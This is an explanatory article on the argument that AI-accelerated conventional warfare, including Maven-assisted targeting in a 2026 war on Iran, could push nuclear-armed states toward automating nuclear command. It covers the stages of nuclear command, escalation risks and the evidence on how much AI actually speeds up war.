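# Faster conventional warfare with AI and the pressure to automate nuclear command

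## Nuclear command and the argument about speed

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and strike targets faster. Some scholars of international security argue that this could change how states control their nuclear weapons. In their view, a nuclear-armed state may hand more of its nuclear command to machines if it fears quickly losing a conventional war (one fought without nuclear weapons), or losing its leaders and nuclear forces during one. The furthest step would be automated launch, in which a system, once switched on, can fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision. Partial automation is much older and more common. Machines help with warning, analysis, planning or passing on orders, but a human still decides on launch.

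Nuclear command means the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. Specialists call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The American system has more than 250 components, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), and it grew piece by piece. In the mid-1950s the United States and Canada began a line of 57 radar stations across the Arctic to watch for Soviet bombers. The shortage of time that worries people about AI was already a problem by 1957, when the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes. The Arctic radars could not detect it. Missile-warning radars followed in 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s.

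Other nuclear states organize their command systems differently. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a simpler Chinese system with little Cold War hardware to replace, and Indian and Pakistani systems whose command hubs sit close to the political centers. This raises the worry that one strike could disable a great deal.

### From detection to launch

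Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile in mid-flight. As Saltini and colleagues explain, computers raise an alert automatically when a heat signature or flight path crosses a preset threshold, and US practice requires at least two independent sensor systems to register the threat. Automated launch could use the same sensors, but their alerts would go into a rule for firing instead of prompting people to examine the data.

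In the next step, assessment, software calculates each missile's trajectory, its likely point of impact and the time left, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases. Staff then confirm the automated displays by voice with the sensor sites, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, and the commander of the joint US-Canadian air defense command judges whether the warning is valid. The two sources of data should also rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared, so that one fault is less likely to produce false readings in both. Automated launch would remove the voice checks and the commander's judgment, so designers would have to decide in advance which combination of signals counts as an attack.

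If checks support the warning, an emergency conference call brings in the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Software already helps at this stage too, by tracking the readiness of the nuclear forces without anyone having to poll them and by displaying the options and their consequences. An automated launch system could still notify leaders, and its builders might give them a veto, but the launch would still count as automated because the system would fire if nobody responded.

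In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a National Security Council document of 1948. Missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). To fire before they land, the United States would have to complete every step in that time. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. This is an example of decision time, the interval between learning of a danger and the last moment at which leaders can act on it.

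No machine decides whether to launch. With automated launch, a leader would make that decision earlier, when switching the system on, without knowing the facts of the attack it would respond to.

Sending the order is the most automated step. Once a human has decided to launch, pre-programmed systems compose the authenticated message, so an automated system would add only the decision to launch. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a US network that came online in 1968. Once a person had started it, it could transmit the order even if an attack then destroyed the command centers. The United States also developed a rocket that would broadcast launch codes from the sky if leaders could not transmit them any other way. Bruce Blair, a specialist on US nuclear command quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2020), said that in ordinary conditions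 the war room would execute the order "in a minute or so".

Last, crews fire the weapons. Blair put the delay for land-based missiles at two minutes. Automation shortened this step as well: US missiles reportedly point at the open ocean in peacetime, and the force could switch to wartime targets in about 10 seconds. After liftoff a missile steers itself. To automate the launch itself, a state would have to connect the firing rule directly to the missiles, or else send crews an order that they would obey as if it came from their leader. (The Soviet Perimeter system, a semi-automated arrangement for retaliation, reportedly left the final act to duty officers in a bunker.)

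Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that many parts of the nuclear infrastructure have run automatically since the 1960s. Saltini and colleagues stress that the American decision-support systems make no launch decisions. A state that wanted automated launch would therefore already have most of the parts, and would be giving up the human judgment in the middle of the sequence.

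### What nuclear forces have to guarantee

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. An opponent could try to eliminate this capability in two ways. A disarming strike aims to destroy the weapons before their owner can use them. Decapitation kills the leaders or cuts them off from their forces, so the forces still have intact weapons but never receive the order to launch them.

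States had remedies for both dangers long before AI, and automation is an alternative to them. One is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. This saves the missiles from destruction in their silos, but it depends on the sensors being right. Another is predelegation, in which leaders authorize lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. This protects against decapitation, but it lets more people make the decision. States can also raise the alert level of their forces, hide them better or build more of them.

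Every such remedy faces what specialists call the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. These demands conflict because a lock that stops an unauthorized launch may also block an authorized one in the chaos of an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, called it effectively "impossible" to satisfy both. Launch on warning, predelegation and automated launch all favor "always". Automated launch would guarantee retaliation by removing the need for a person to act, but it would also remove someone who might have noticed a false alarm.

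Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly raises the level of violence. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts intentionally but doesn't realize that it is crossing an opponent's red line. Accidental escalation is an act that nobody in charge intended, caused by a malfunction, human error or incomplete control over the forces. The argument about speed combines deliberate and accidental escalation, because a state deliberately adopts a quicker nuclear posture, which then makes an accident more likely to end in a launch.

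### The argument as its authors give it

The fullest early statement of the argument about speed is the section "Speed in Conventional War" in the 2019 paper by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and co-authors who worked on defense policy in Washington. They start from a prediction by Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, that algorithms will push war to "machine speed", a pace too fast for people to judge each step. They then make two arguments that are easy to confuse.

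If a state fears that an adversary could disarm it before it can respond, Horowitz and colleagues write, it might automate more of its nuclear launch process, put its arsenal on higher alert, predelegate authority to field commanders or adopt a doctrine of striking first. They present these measures as ways to defeat a disarming strike and to keep the ability to retaliate when facing conventional defeat. Any of them could lead a state to use nuclear weapons first.

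The other line of argument concerns the conventional war. Autonomous systems react faster than people, so an aircraft that flies itself might evade air defenses or win a dogfight more often. Enough of these advantages together make a whole campaign move faster. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decision-making. The slower side might fear losing quickly, or falling so far behind events that it could not tell it was about to lose. Leaders who thought their regime or their nuclear command was in danger could then feel pressure to escalate early, in the worst case to nuclear use.

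The first line of argument includes automation as one option among four, while the second ends in hasty escalation by human beings. Horowitz seems to have connected the two more closely when speaking. *NTI Seminar*, Sullivan's summary of a seminar Horowitz gave at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports him saying that fighting at machine speed can also mean losing faster, and that fear of this could push leaders to automate their first-strike capability. Automating a first strike is more alarming than automating retaliation, because a first strike does not wait for a nuclear attack.

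In his 2026 article, Horowitz emphasizes leaders' ability to think. He writes that in a crisis or a conventional war, states may fear losing so quickly that they have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, even to avoid decapitation. He adds that people under time pressure fall back on rapid, intuitive judgment. Other technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, also shorten the time available, but he thinks AI is different because it both speeds up the war and tempts people to hand their judgment to an algorithm. Yet he names launch on warning and predelegation as the likely resulting postures, not automated launch, and he gives several reasons why the danger may be overstated.

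*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) explicitly links faster conventional war to automated nuclear launch. It gives three motives for automating nuclear use. A state may fear decapitation by a stronger nuclear power. It may fear rapid conventional defeat as AI speeds up war, and automate before a possible decapitation. Or it may be losing a conventional war and want to make its nuclear threats more believable. The paper's survey evidence concerns the last motive, coercion. The paper discusses the rapid-defeat motive in one sentence, with no case or data to support it. Schwartz and Horowitz also say that most leaders are unlikely to take such an extreme step.

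Horowitz contributed to all of these versions, so their agreement should not count as several independent judgments. In the 2026 article he writes that the integration of AI into nuclear systems is at too early a stage to assess empirically. The argument so far rests on reasoning about incentives, and all the versions include some form of the same condition, that the pressure should be strongest on states that doubt their second-strike capability.

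### Four links

Put in order, the argument has four links:

1. AI speeds up conventional military operations.
2. That speed threatens a nuclear-armed state with rapid defeat, or with the loss of its leaders or nuclear forces.
3. The threatened state wants a nuclear response that is faster or surer.
4. It chooses automation to get one.

Each step in this argument can be false even if the others are true. AI might speed up the choice of targets while fuel, ammunition and troop movements still set the pace of the war. A state might lose territory in a fast war without any danger to its government or its missiles. Whether they are in danger depends partly on entanglement, the sharing of bases, sensors and communications by conventional and nuclear forces, which can turn an attack on one into an attack on the other. A state in real danger might still prefer to slow things down, negotiate or rely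 on submarines that nobody can find. A state that wants a faster or surer response can predelegate launch authority or launch on warning, and a human makes the decision in both cases.

A reader could find every step in a chain like this plausible and still think the outcome unlikely, because all the steps have to hold. If, purely for illustration, each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent.

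Even if the chain breaks, a state could still automate nuclear launch for other reasons. It might fear a nuclear first strike or want to make a threat more believable, and neither motive depends on AI or a fast conventional war. Evidence that a state has automated part of its nuclear command is therefore of little use in judging this argument unless it also shows what the state was afraid of.

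## How AI speeds up conventional military operations

AI has sped up some parts of conventional warfare more than others, and the clearest gains are in targeting. A military staff has to find a possible target, identify it, approve the attack, assign a weapon, strike, and assess the damage, a sequence soldiers call the kill chain. Most of the public evidence about AI's effect on this sequence concerns one system, the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

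### What AI does at each step

Armed forces collect far more imagery than they can look at. A commercial satellite company told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. In Maven, image-recognition models scan the images first and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* By 2024 the system drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

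To identify the object in the box, an analyst compares the picture with radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Analysts used to collect these as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the program's founding director, said that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analyzing it. Maven puts the sources on one map. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also search thousands of detections for patterns. According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven to pick out points of interest but does not create targets directly.

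Humans still approve the targets. Maven passes the request up the chain of command, and operators click through a list to accept or reject targets and rank them, according to the news site Hvylya. Software may also supply some of the reasoning behind these decisions. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, mentions a function that applies automated legal reasoning to the grounds for a strike.

Maven also ranks the aircraft and weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. The ranking is complicated because a more distant target may need a different aircraft, crew and fuel plan. Planning an assault usually takes about 40 specialists, according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, and AI can now work through the effects of a change at once.

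AI changes the strike itself least because it doesn't make bombers fly faster, but it can make the flight safer. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a commander who credits AI with getting threat warnings to the cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. After the strike, software combines images, radar and heat readings to estimate the damage, which helps staff decide what to hit again.

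### Time per target and targets per day

Claims about speed often confuse latency with throughput. Latency is the time from the start of the search for a target to the strike on it. Throughput is the number of targets a force deals with in a day. AI can raise throughput a great deal while changing latency much less.

| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find | 6 | 6 |
| Identify | 2 | 0.2 |
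| Approve | 1 | 0.1 |
| Assign a weapon | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fly to the target and strike | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 8.4 |

In this example, AI cuts the desk work between searching and flying by 90 percent, from four hours to 24 minutes. The total time falls by only 30 percent, from 12 hours to 8.4, because searching and flying still take eight hours. Even if the desk work took no time, the total would still be eight hours.

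The saving is larger against a target that moves, because only the time between sighting and strike matters, and that falls from six hours to 2.4. Suppose a missile launcher stays in one place for four hours, then drives off. The slower force's strike would always arrive too late. If the faster force spotted the launcher at a random moment during its stay, it would catch it about 40 percent of the time. The same saving would hardly matter against a factory or an airfield, which stays in place.

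Suppose a targeting staff can put in 400 hours of work a day. If each target takes four hours of staff time, the staff can process 100 targets a day. If software cuts that time to 0.4 hours, they can process 1,000. But if the air force can deliver only 400 weapons a day, one per target, strikes rise fourfold rather than tenfold, and any additional targets join a backlog. At 400 strikes a day, a stock of 12,000 weapons would last 30 days.

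Measurements of Maven are scarce, and they cover different things. In an early exercise by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, work that might have taken five hours took one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The best-known figure is about staffing rather than speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, where the older cell had more than 2,000. Probasco interviewed participants and watched one exercise but withheld operational details because the military still uses the system, so outsiders can't check how similar the two workloads were. An exercise is also easier than a war. A senior targeting officer in the same corps gave a more modest estimate, that one analyst could process about 80 potential targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

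The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's image-recognition models, has disclosed a time of under ten minutes from finding a target to attacking it in Ukraine. A force can strike that quickly only if a gun or drone is already in range, so the figure doesn't apply to a campaign in which bombers fly for hours.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The largest test so far began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had helped cut processes that took hours or days to seconds.

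It is hard to tell how much of the pace came from AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). CSIS quotes a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, in which an anonymous official credited image recognition with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Rudaw relays a claim that Maven's capacity rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. These figures are probably versions of a single estimate, since 100 × 10 × 5 is 5,000.

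US forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day. They hit nearly 2,000 in the first 100 hours, according to Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. If 1,000 of those were hit on the first day, the rate over the next three days was about 320 a day. Al-Monitor cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. If Maven really could process 5,000 targets a day, the campaign must have been limited by aircraft, munitions or the supply of targets worth hitting rather than by processing.

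Prior planning probably explains much of the number of strikes on the first day. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has said that targeting a thousand sites for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took six months. An attacker who chooses the date can do this work beforehand, with or without AI, and then carry out all the strikes at once. The drop of about two-thirds after the first day fits this explanation, but tired crews and diminishing surprise would also cause a drop.

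The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* gives AI more credit. It notes that American aircraft flew around 1,300 offensive sorties on the first day of serious fighting in both 1991 and 2003. Together, the United States and Israel are thought to have exceeded that number on February 28 with much smaller deployed forces, which The Economist attributes to quicker and more precise identification of targets. The smaller forces support this explanation, but the attackers also had unusual freedom in the air. Just Security describes an American "air supremacy" that let aircraft strike with relative impunity.

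Israel struck 11,000 targets in Gaza in the first 23 days of its 2023 campaign, which Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calculates as about 478 a day. That is more than the American average in Iran. Both attackers used AI targeting systems, but Israel was bombing a small territory next door. Even with AI, distance and the number of available aircraft could make a large difference to the pace of strikes.

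It seems most likely that AI let the United States build and refresh a very long target list much faster and with far fewer people, while aircraft and munitions determined how fast it struck the targets. This would still be a large change, because a state that once needed months of visible preparation might need weeks, and it could keep finding new targets after the prepared ones ran out. Even so, by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list had been "mostly exhausted", according to Axios sources cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

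### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The strike became the main example in the public debate about AI targeting, and it is also relevant to where the speed of the strikes came from.

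Most accounts agree that old intelligence was part of the cause. US personnel believed the site was a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the record. The target came from a file several years old, which is also some evidence that the first day's target list drew on work done long before the war.

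Maven's role in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the target. In a CNN report carried by the local broadcaster KEYT, an official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

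The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (July 2026) reports that three sources told CNN the military's targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If the sources are right, some of the first day's speed came from skipping a check, which any army could do without AI. AI may still have made skipping more tempting, since a longer list of targets means more checks. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that misunderstandings about AI in these strikes hide the deeper question of how quickly armed forces are trading deliberation for speed.

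Checking intelligence need not be slow. Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). Central Command has tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Automated checks could have caught the error in Minab only if the data included newer information about the site.

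### When two automated forces meet

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes the Pentagon's use of AI in Iran as mostly support for intelligence analysis and planning. This gave people faster tools. The claims about "machine speed" and a "battlefield singularity" go further and describe fighting that people can't follow at all.

Some descriptions of the Iran war blur the distinction between recommending a target and acting on the recommendation. The geographer Craig Jones told Fortune (2026) that AI recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought", but a recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it. That delay can become very short. Probasco reports that army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. If a cell of 20 people split that work evenly, with one person per decision, each would have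 72 seconds to choose or dismiss a target. A human would formally make every decision, but would have little time to investigate doubts.

Some defenses against incoming missiles and mortar shells can already fire without human approval because people would react too late. In 2016 Robert Work, then at the Pentagon, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Such competition could spread machine-speed operations even if neither side wants them, as long as each believes that pausing for human approval would lose the fight.

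*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a scenario in which two hostile forces deploy swarms of autonomous drones close to each other during a crisis. Each side's software has to respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, or that side may lose its swarm. One swarm's sensors mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, so it evades or fires. The other side's software then detects a real hostile move and responds. If each reaction took half a second, 240 reactions could occur in the two minutes a commander might need to understand the situation.

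Neither side could test for this in advance, because it can't rehearse against the other's real software. Each program might work as its designers intended and still cause trouble in combination with the other. Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example from 2011, when the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. For example, if one program always charges 1 percent less than its rival and the other always charges 25 percent more, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, and a $100 book passes $20 million in under 60 rounds. Two military systems that each answered an apparent attack with slightly more force than they detected would escalate in the same way.

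Altmann and Sauer's more serious example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a sudden collapse of American stock indices. Circuit breakers, which suspend trading automatically, stopped the slide. Altmann and Sauer point out that hostile states, unlike traders in a market, have no authority over them that could impose such rules on everyone. Each state could build a pause into its own weapons but would fear that the other had not.

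The analogy is limited because trading programs can exchange orders at almost no cost, while small drones carry little power and payloads of a few hundred grams at most. A runaway fight between swarms might therefore end without spreading. The larger danger would then come from how leaders interpreted the fight or from what was near it. Altmann and Sauer worry in particular about attacks on nuclear command systems. They also say that the mechanism requires both sides to have such weapons. The Iran conflict is poor evidence on this because one side controlled the air. For now, the claim rests on reasoning and civilian examples, and it describes fights lasting seconds or minutes, which is far short of a "battlefield singularity" across a whole campaign.

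### What stays slow

Skeptics doubt that faster targeting will make wars faster. The political scientist Jon Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb have argued that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgment more valuable. Both are scarce in war. The data are ambiguous because enemies hide and deceive, and people disagree about what they are fighting for. On this view, armed forces that adopt AI should expect more friction and argument over how to use it rather than sudden robotic victories.

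Some evidence supports the point about data. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and it did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. Those results are a few years old, and the system has improved since. Probasco also describes soldiers noticing that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed. They worked with the developers to improve it. That is reassuring, but it required people who knew what good performance looked like.

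The American military plans its daily air sorties on a decades-old 72-hour cycle. CSET, the Georgetown University center that published Probasco's study, thinks AI could make both this planning and the resupply of ammunition to artillery units faster, with fewer people, though with new risks. This weakens the skeptics' case somewhat, because planning is mostly information work and AI may shorten it. Software can also tell a supply officer sooner which battery is running out of shells, but a truck still has to deliver them. Organizations are also slow. CSIS cites a 2025 report by the US government's audit office, which found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its program for linking sensors and commanders across the services, and that its restrictive data rules got in the way.

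The political part of a war may be the slowest. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that leaders had conflated the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. The targeting systems maximize the number of potential targets, but they do not establish whether hitting those targets will make the other government give in.

Tactical speed is therefore the wrong measure of whether a state could be defeated suddenly. Operational speed is the speed of the campaign relative to the opponent. Cooper implied something similar when he said, in a video quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*, that AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The best evidence of operational speed would be an opponent losing something important faster than it could recover, such as its air defenses, a large piece of territory or the ability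 to command its forces. An attacker that disables 50 missile launchers a day while the defender repairs 45 has high tactical speed but little operational speed. Other evidence would be a much shorter planning cycle, or a pace of attack that continues after the first shortage of munitions.

The war in Ukraine shows that faster strikes can slow an army's advance. Drones there can find and hit a vehicle within minutes, yet the front line moved slowly between 2023 and 2025. Fast targeting was partly responsible, because troops who gathered in the open for an attack were easy to find and hit.

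Iran is a mixed case. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and within about 100 hours US aircraft had essentially neutralized the country's air defenses. Stealth aircraft, surprise and weak defenses could account for much of this speed without AI. Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days. Nearly nine months after the war began, however, Khamenei's son was leading the country, and Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

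## How a fast conventional war can threaten a nuclear-armed state

The attack on Iran killed the country's leader in a day and left its airspace open to the attackers within a week, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state under a similar attack could be endangered in three ways. Conventional strikes could destroy some of its nuclear weapons, or the radars and communications it needs to use them. Strikes could kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. Or the state could be losing, with its leaders alive and its nuclear forces intact, and consider using a nuclear weapon to stop the war.

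Automated retaliation would help a state that expects to want to strike back but fears it won't be able to. A government that is only losing a conventional war can still order a launch. It has to decide whether a nuclear strike, or the threat of one, would leave it better off. A machine that retaliates only after a nuclear attack wouldn't help, because no such attack has happened.

| Danger | What the state may lose | What its leaders want | Would automated retaliation help? |
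|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to nuclear forces or command | Missiles, warning, communications | To retaliate before the damage or in spite of it | Yes, if missiles survive or leave in time |
| Decapitation | The people who can give the order | Retaliation without them | Yes |
| Conventional defeat | Territory, the army, perhaps power | An end to the war on bearable terms | No. They have reason to threaten nuclear use or to order it early |

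The usual reason for automating nuclear command, given for example in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), is fear of a nuclear first strike on the command system. Faster conventional war would add to the pressure to automate only if it produced the same fear. It could do so indirectly, because a losing government may expect the enemy to try to kill its leaders next, which would give it a reason to automate.

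### Damage to nuclear forces and their command

Conventional operations can damage nuclear forces without anyone intending it. The political scientist Barry Posen made this argument about a hypothetical war between NATO and the Soviet Union in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the most important works on the subject. NATO ships hunting Soviet attack submarines would also have threatened the missile submarines in the same northern waters. NATO aircraft would have bombed air-defense radars to clear a path for other aircraft, which would have left the Soviet Union less able to see a nuclear attack coming.

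James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, updated the argument in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), pointing out that nonnuclear weapons can increasingly reach command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces, even in space or far from the fighting. Russia's early-warning radars, for example, watch for nuclear missiles and also track objects in space. In a conventional war, the United States might bomb those radars to protect its satellites, according to *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao 2018). Leaders in Moscow would see that they were losing their warning of a nuclear attack, and could easily conclude that one was on its way.

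Weapons can cause similar confusion. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If US forces hunted DF-26s that they believed were conventional, they might destroy nuclear weapons by mistake. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton calls this "extremely escalatory" from China's point of view. An underwater drone looking for attack submarines behaves much like one looking for missile submarines. Code that only collects intelligence from a command network can look like code meant to disable the network.

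*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives several reasons why such incidents have become more likely. Nonnuclear weapons have improved, nuclear command relies more on shared equipment, and the United States cut back its spare systems after the Cold War to save money. American, Russian and Chinese war plans also include attacks on the command systems that support an opponent's conventional forces.

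AI doesn't appear on that list, but faster targeting would make the problem worse. Suppose ten radars and communication sites serve both a state's conventional and nuclear forces. If an attacker disabled one a week, the defender would have time to consider what the attacker was after, and perhaps to complain through diplomats. Losing eight on the first night would look to the defender like the start of a disarming strike.

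The United States could misread events in the same way. China or Russia might attack American early-warning satellites to help their conventional missiles get past regional defenses, and Washington might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear attack. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) point to the same risk where nuclear and conventional warning systems mix. Washington might also fear losing its chance to limit the damage of a later nuclear war, since finding an opponent's mobile missiles requires many of the same satellites. But Acton and his co-authors thought the United States was unlikely to worry, for the time being, about being completely disarmed. It would have a reason to threaten or to strike at anti-satellite weapons, but much less reason to automate retaliation.

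China has been the main test case in this literature. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argues that American attacks on China's missiles, submarines, air defenses and command systems could give Chinese leaders reasonable grounds to fear for their nuclear deterrent, and that they might then see limited nuclear use as the least bad choice. But Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the region, put the likelihood of a US-Chinese nuclear crisis at "somewhere between nil and zero". Talmadge disputes this in an essay reprinted as Al Majalla's *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* examines how well China's nuclear forces and command would survive, and concludes that the risk of a conventional war escalating inadvertently is "extremely low".

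Much of this disagreement is about how vulnerable China's arsenal is, and the arsenal has been changing. Talmadge (2021) told a congressional commission that it had been small, vulnerable and at very low readiness "only a decade or two ago". Worry about American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up since then, according to a June 2025 paper from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. If so, China responded to the danger by building more weapons, which does not require automation.

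Talmadge expects limited nuclear use, while Acton, Li and Zhao expect Russia to disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert, issue threats, or begin the launch sequence so that it could fire missiles at very short notice. This last step is close to launch on warning. None of these scholars predicts that a state in this position would hand the launch decision to a machine.

### Decapitation and defeat

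Decapitation is attractive to an attacker because it may require hitting only a few people and the links between them and their forces, rather than the hundreds of missiles an attacker would have to destroy to disarm a large nuclear power. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that missile defenses offer a third way to defeat a second strike, by intercepting whatever the victim launches.

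A purely conventional campaign could include a decapitation strike, because killing leaders and cutting communications also paralyzes an army. Faster intelligence analysis makes it easier to strike while a leader is still in a known place. How much a state has to fear depends on who can authorize a nuclear launch. The leader decides alone in the United States, Russia and France, SIPRI notes, while China may require a collective decision. Losing one leader is more dangerous where no trusted successor is ready, and a collective body may be hard to assemble under attack. Decapitation is always risky for the attacker, however, because it can't rule out that the target has delegated launch authority in advance.

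Of the three dangers, decapitation is the clearest reason to automate. A state whose missiles are vulnerable in their silos can hide them or build more, but if the only people who can give a launch order may die in the first hour, somebody or something else has to be able to give it.

According to SIPRI, leaders can also have an incentive to use nuclear weapons simply because they are losing a conventional war, either to stop a major offensive or to press the opponent into ending the war. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, similarly argues that a failed invasion of Taiwan could be a matter of life and death for China's leaders, who might become more willing to use nuclear weapons than they were before the war.

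AI could add to this pressure by widening the conventional imbalance. Horowitz and colleagues cite Russian strategists who thought robots might eventually be about as effective on the battlefield as nuclear weapons. Speed also adds to the pressure, because a state that is losing quickly has less time to call up reserves or negotiate. In both cases, people make the decision to use nuclear weapons first. To automate that decision, a state would need a machine that could detect defeat, and its leaders would have to accept letting the machine start a nuclear war.

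### Finding every launcher at once

A state has reason to fear a disarming strike only if such a strike could work, and the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that it increasingly could. States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened (reinforced) silos, hiding them, and having many of them. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. One warhead fired at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 standing in 1985 and would leave about 20 today. Two warheads per silo would now leave about two, if each warhead's success is independent of the others.

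Those figures are for nuclear warheads and fixed targets, and AI has little to do with them. AI matters more for finding weapons that move. Lieber and Press recall that the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Since then, radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved, and computers process the results much faster. Mobile missiles are also easier to find because they travel with guards and often with a separate warhead crew. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that an opponent can monitor the radio traffic between these groups and track their vehicles by drone, satellite or hacked security camera. AI is well suited to combining such clues.

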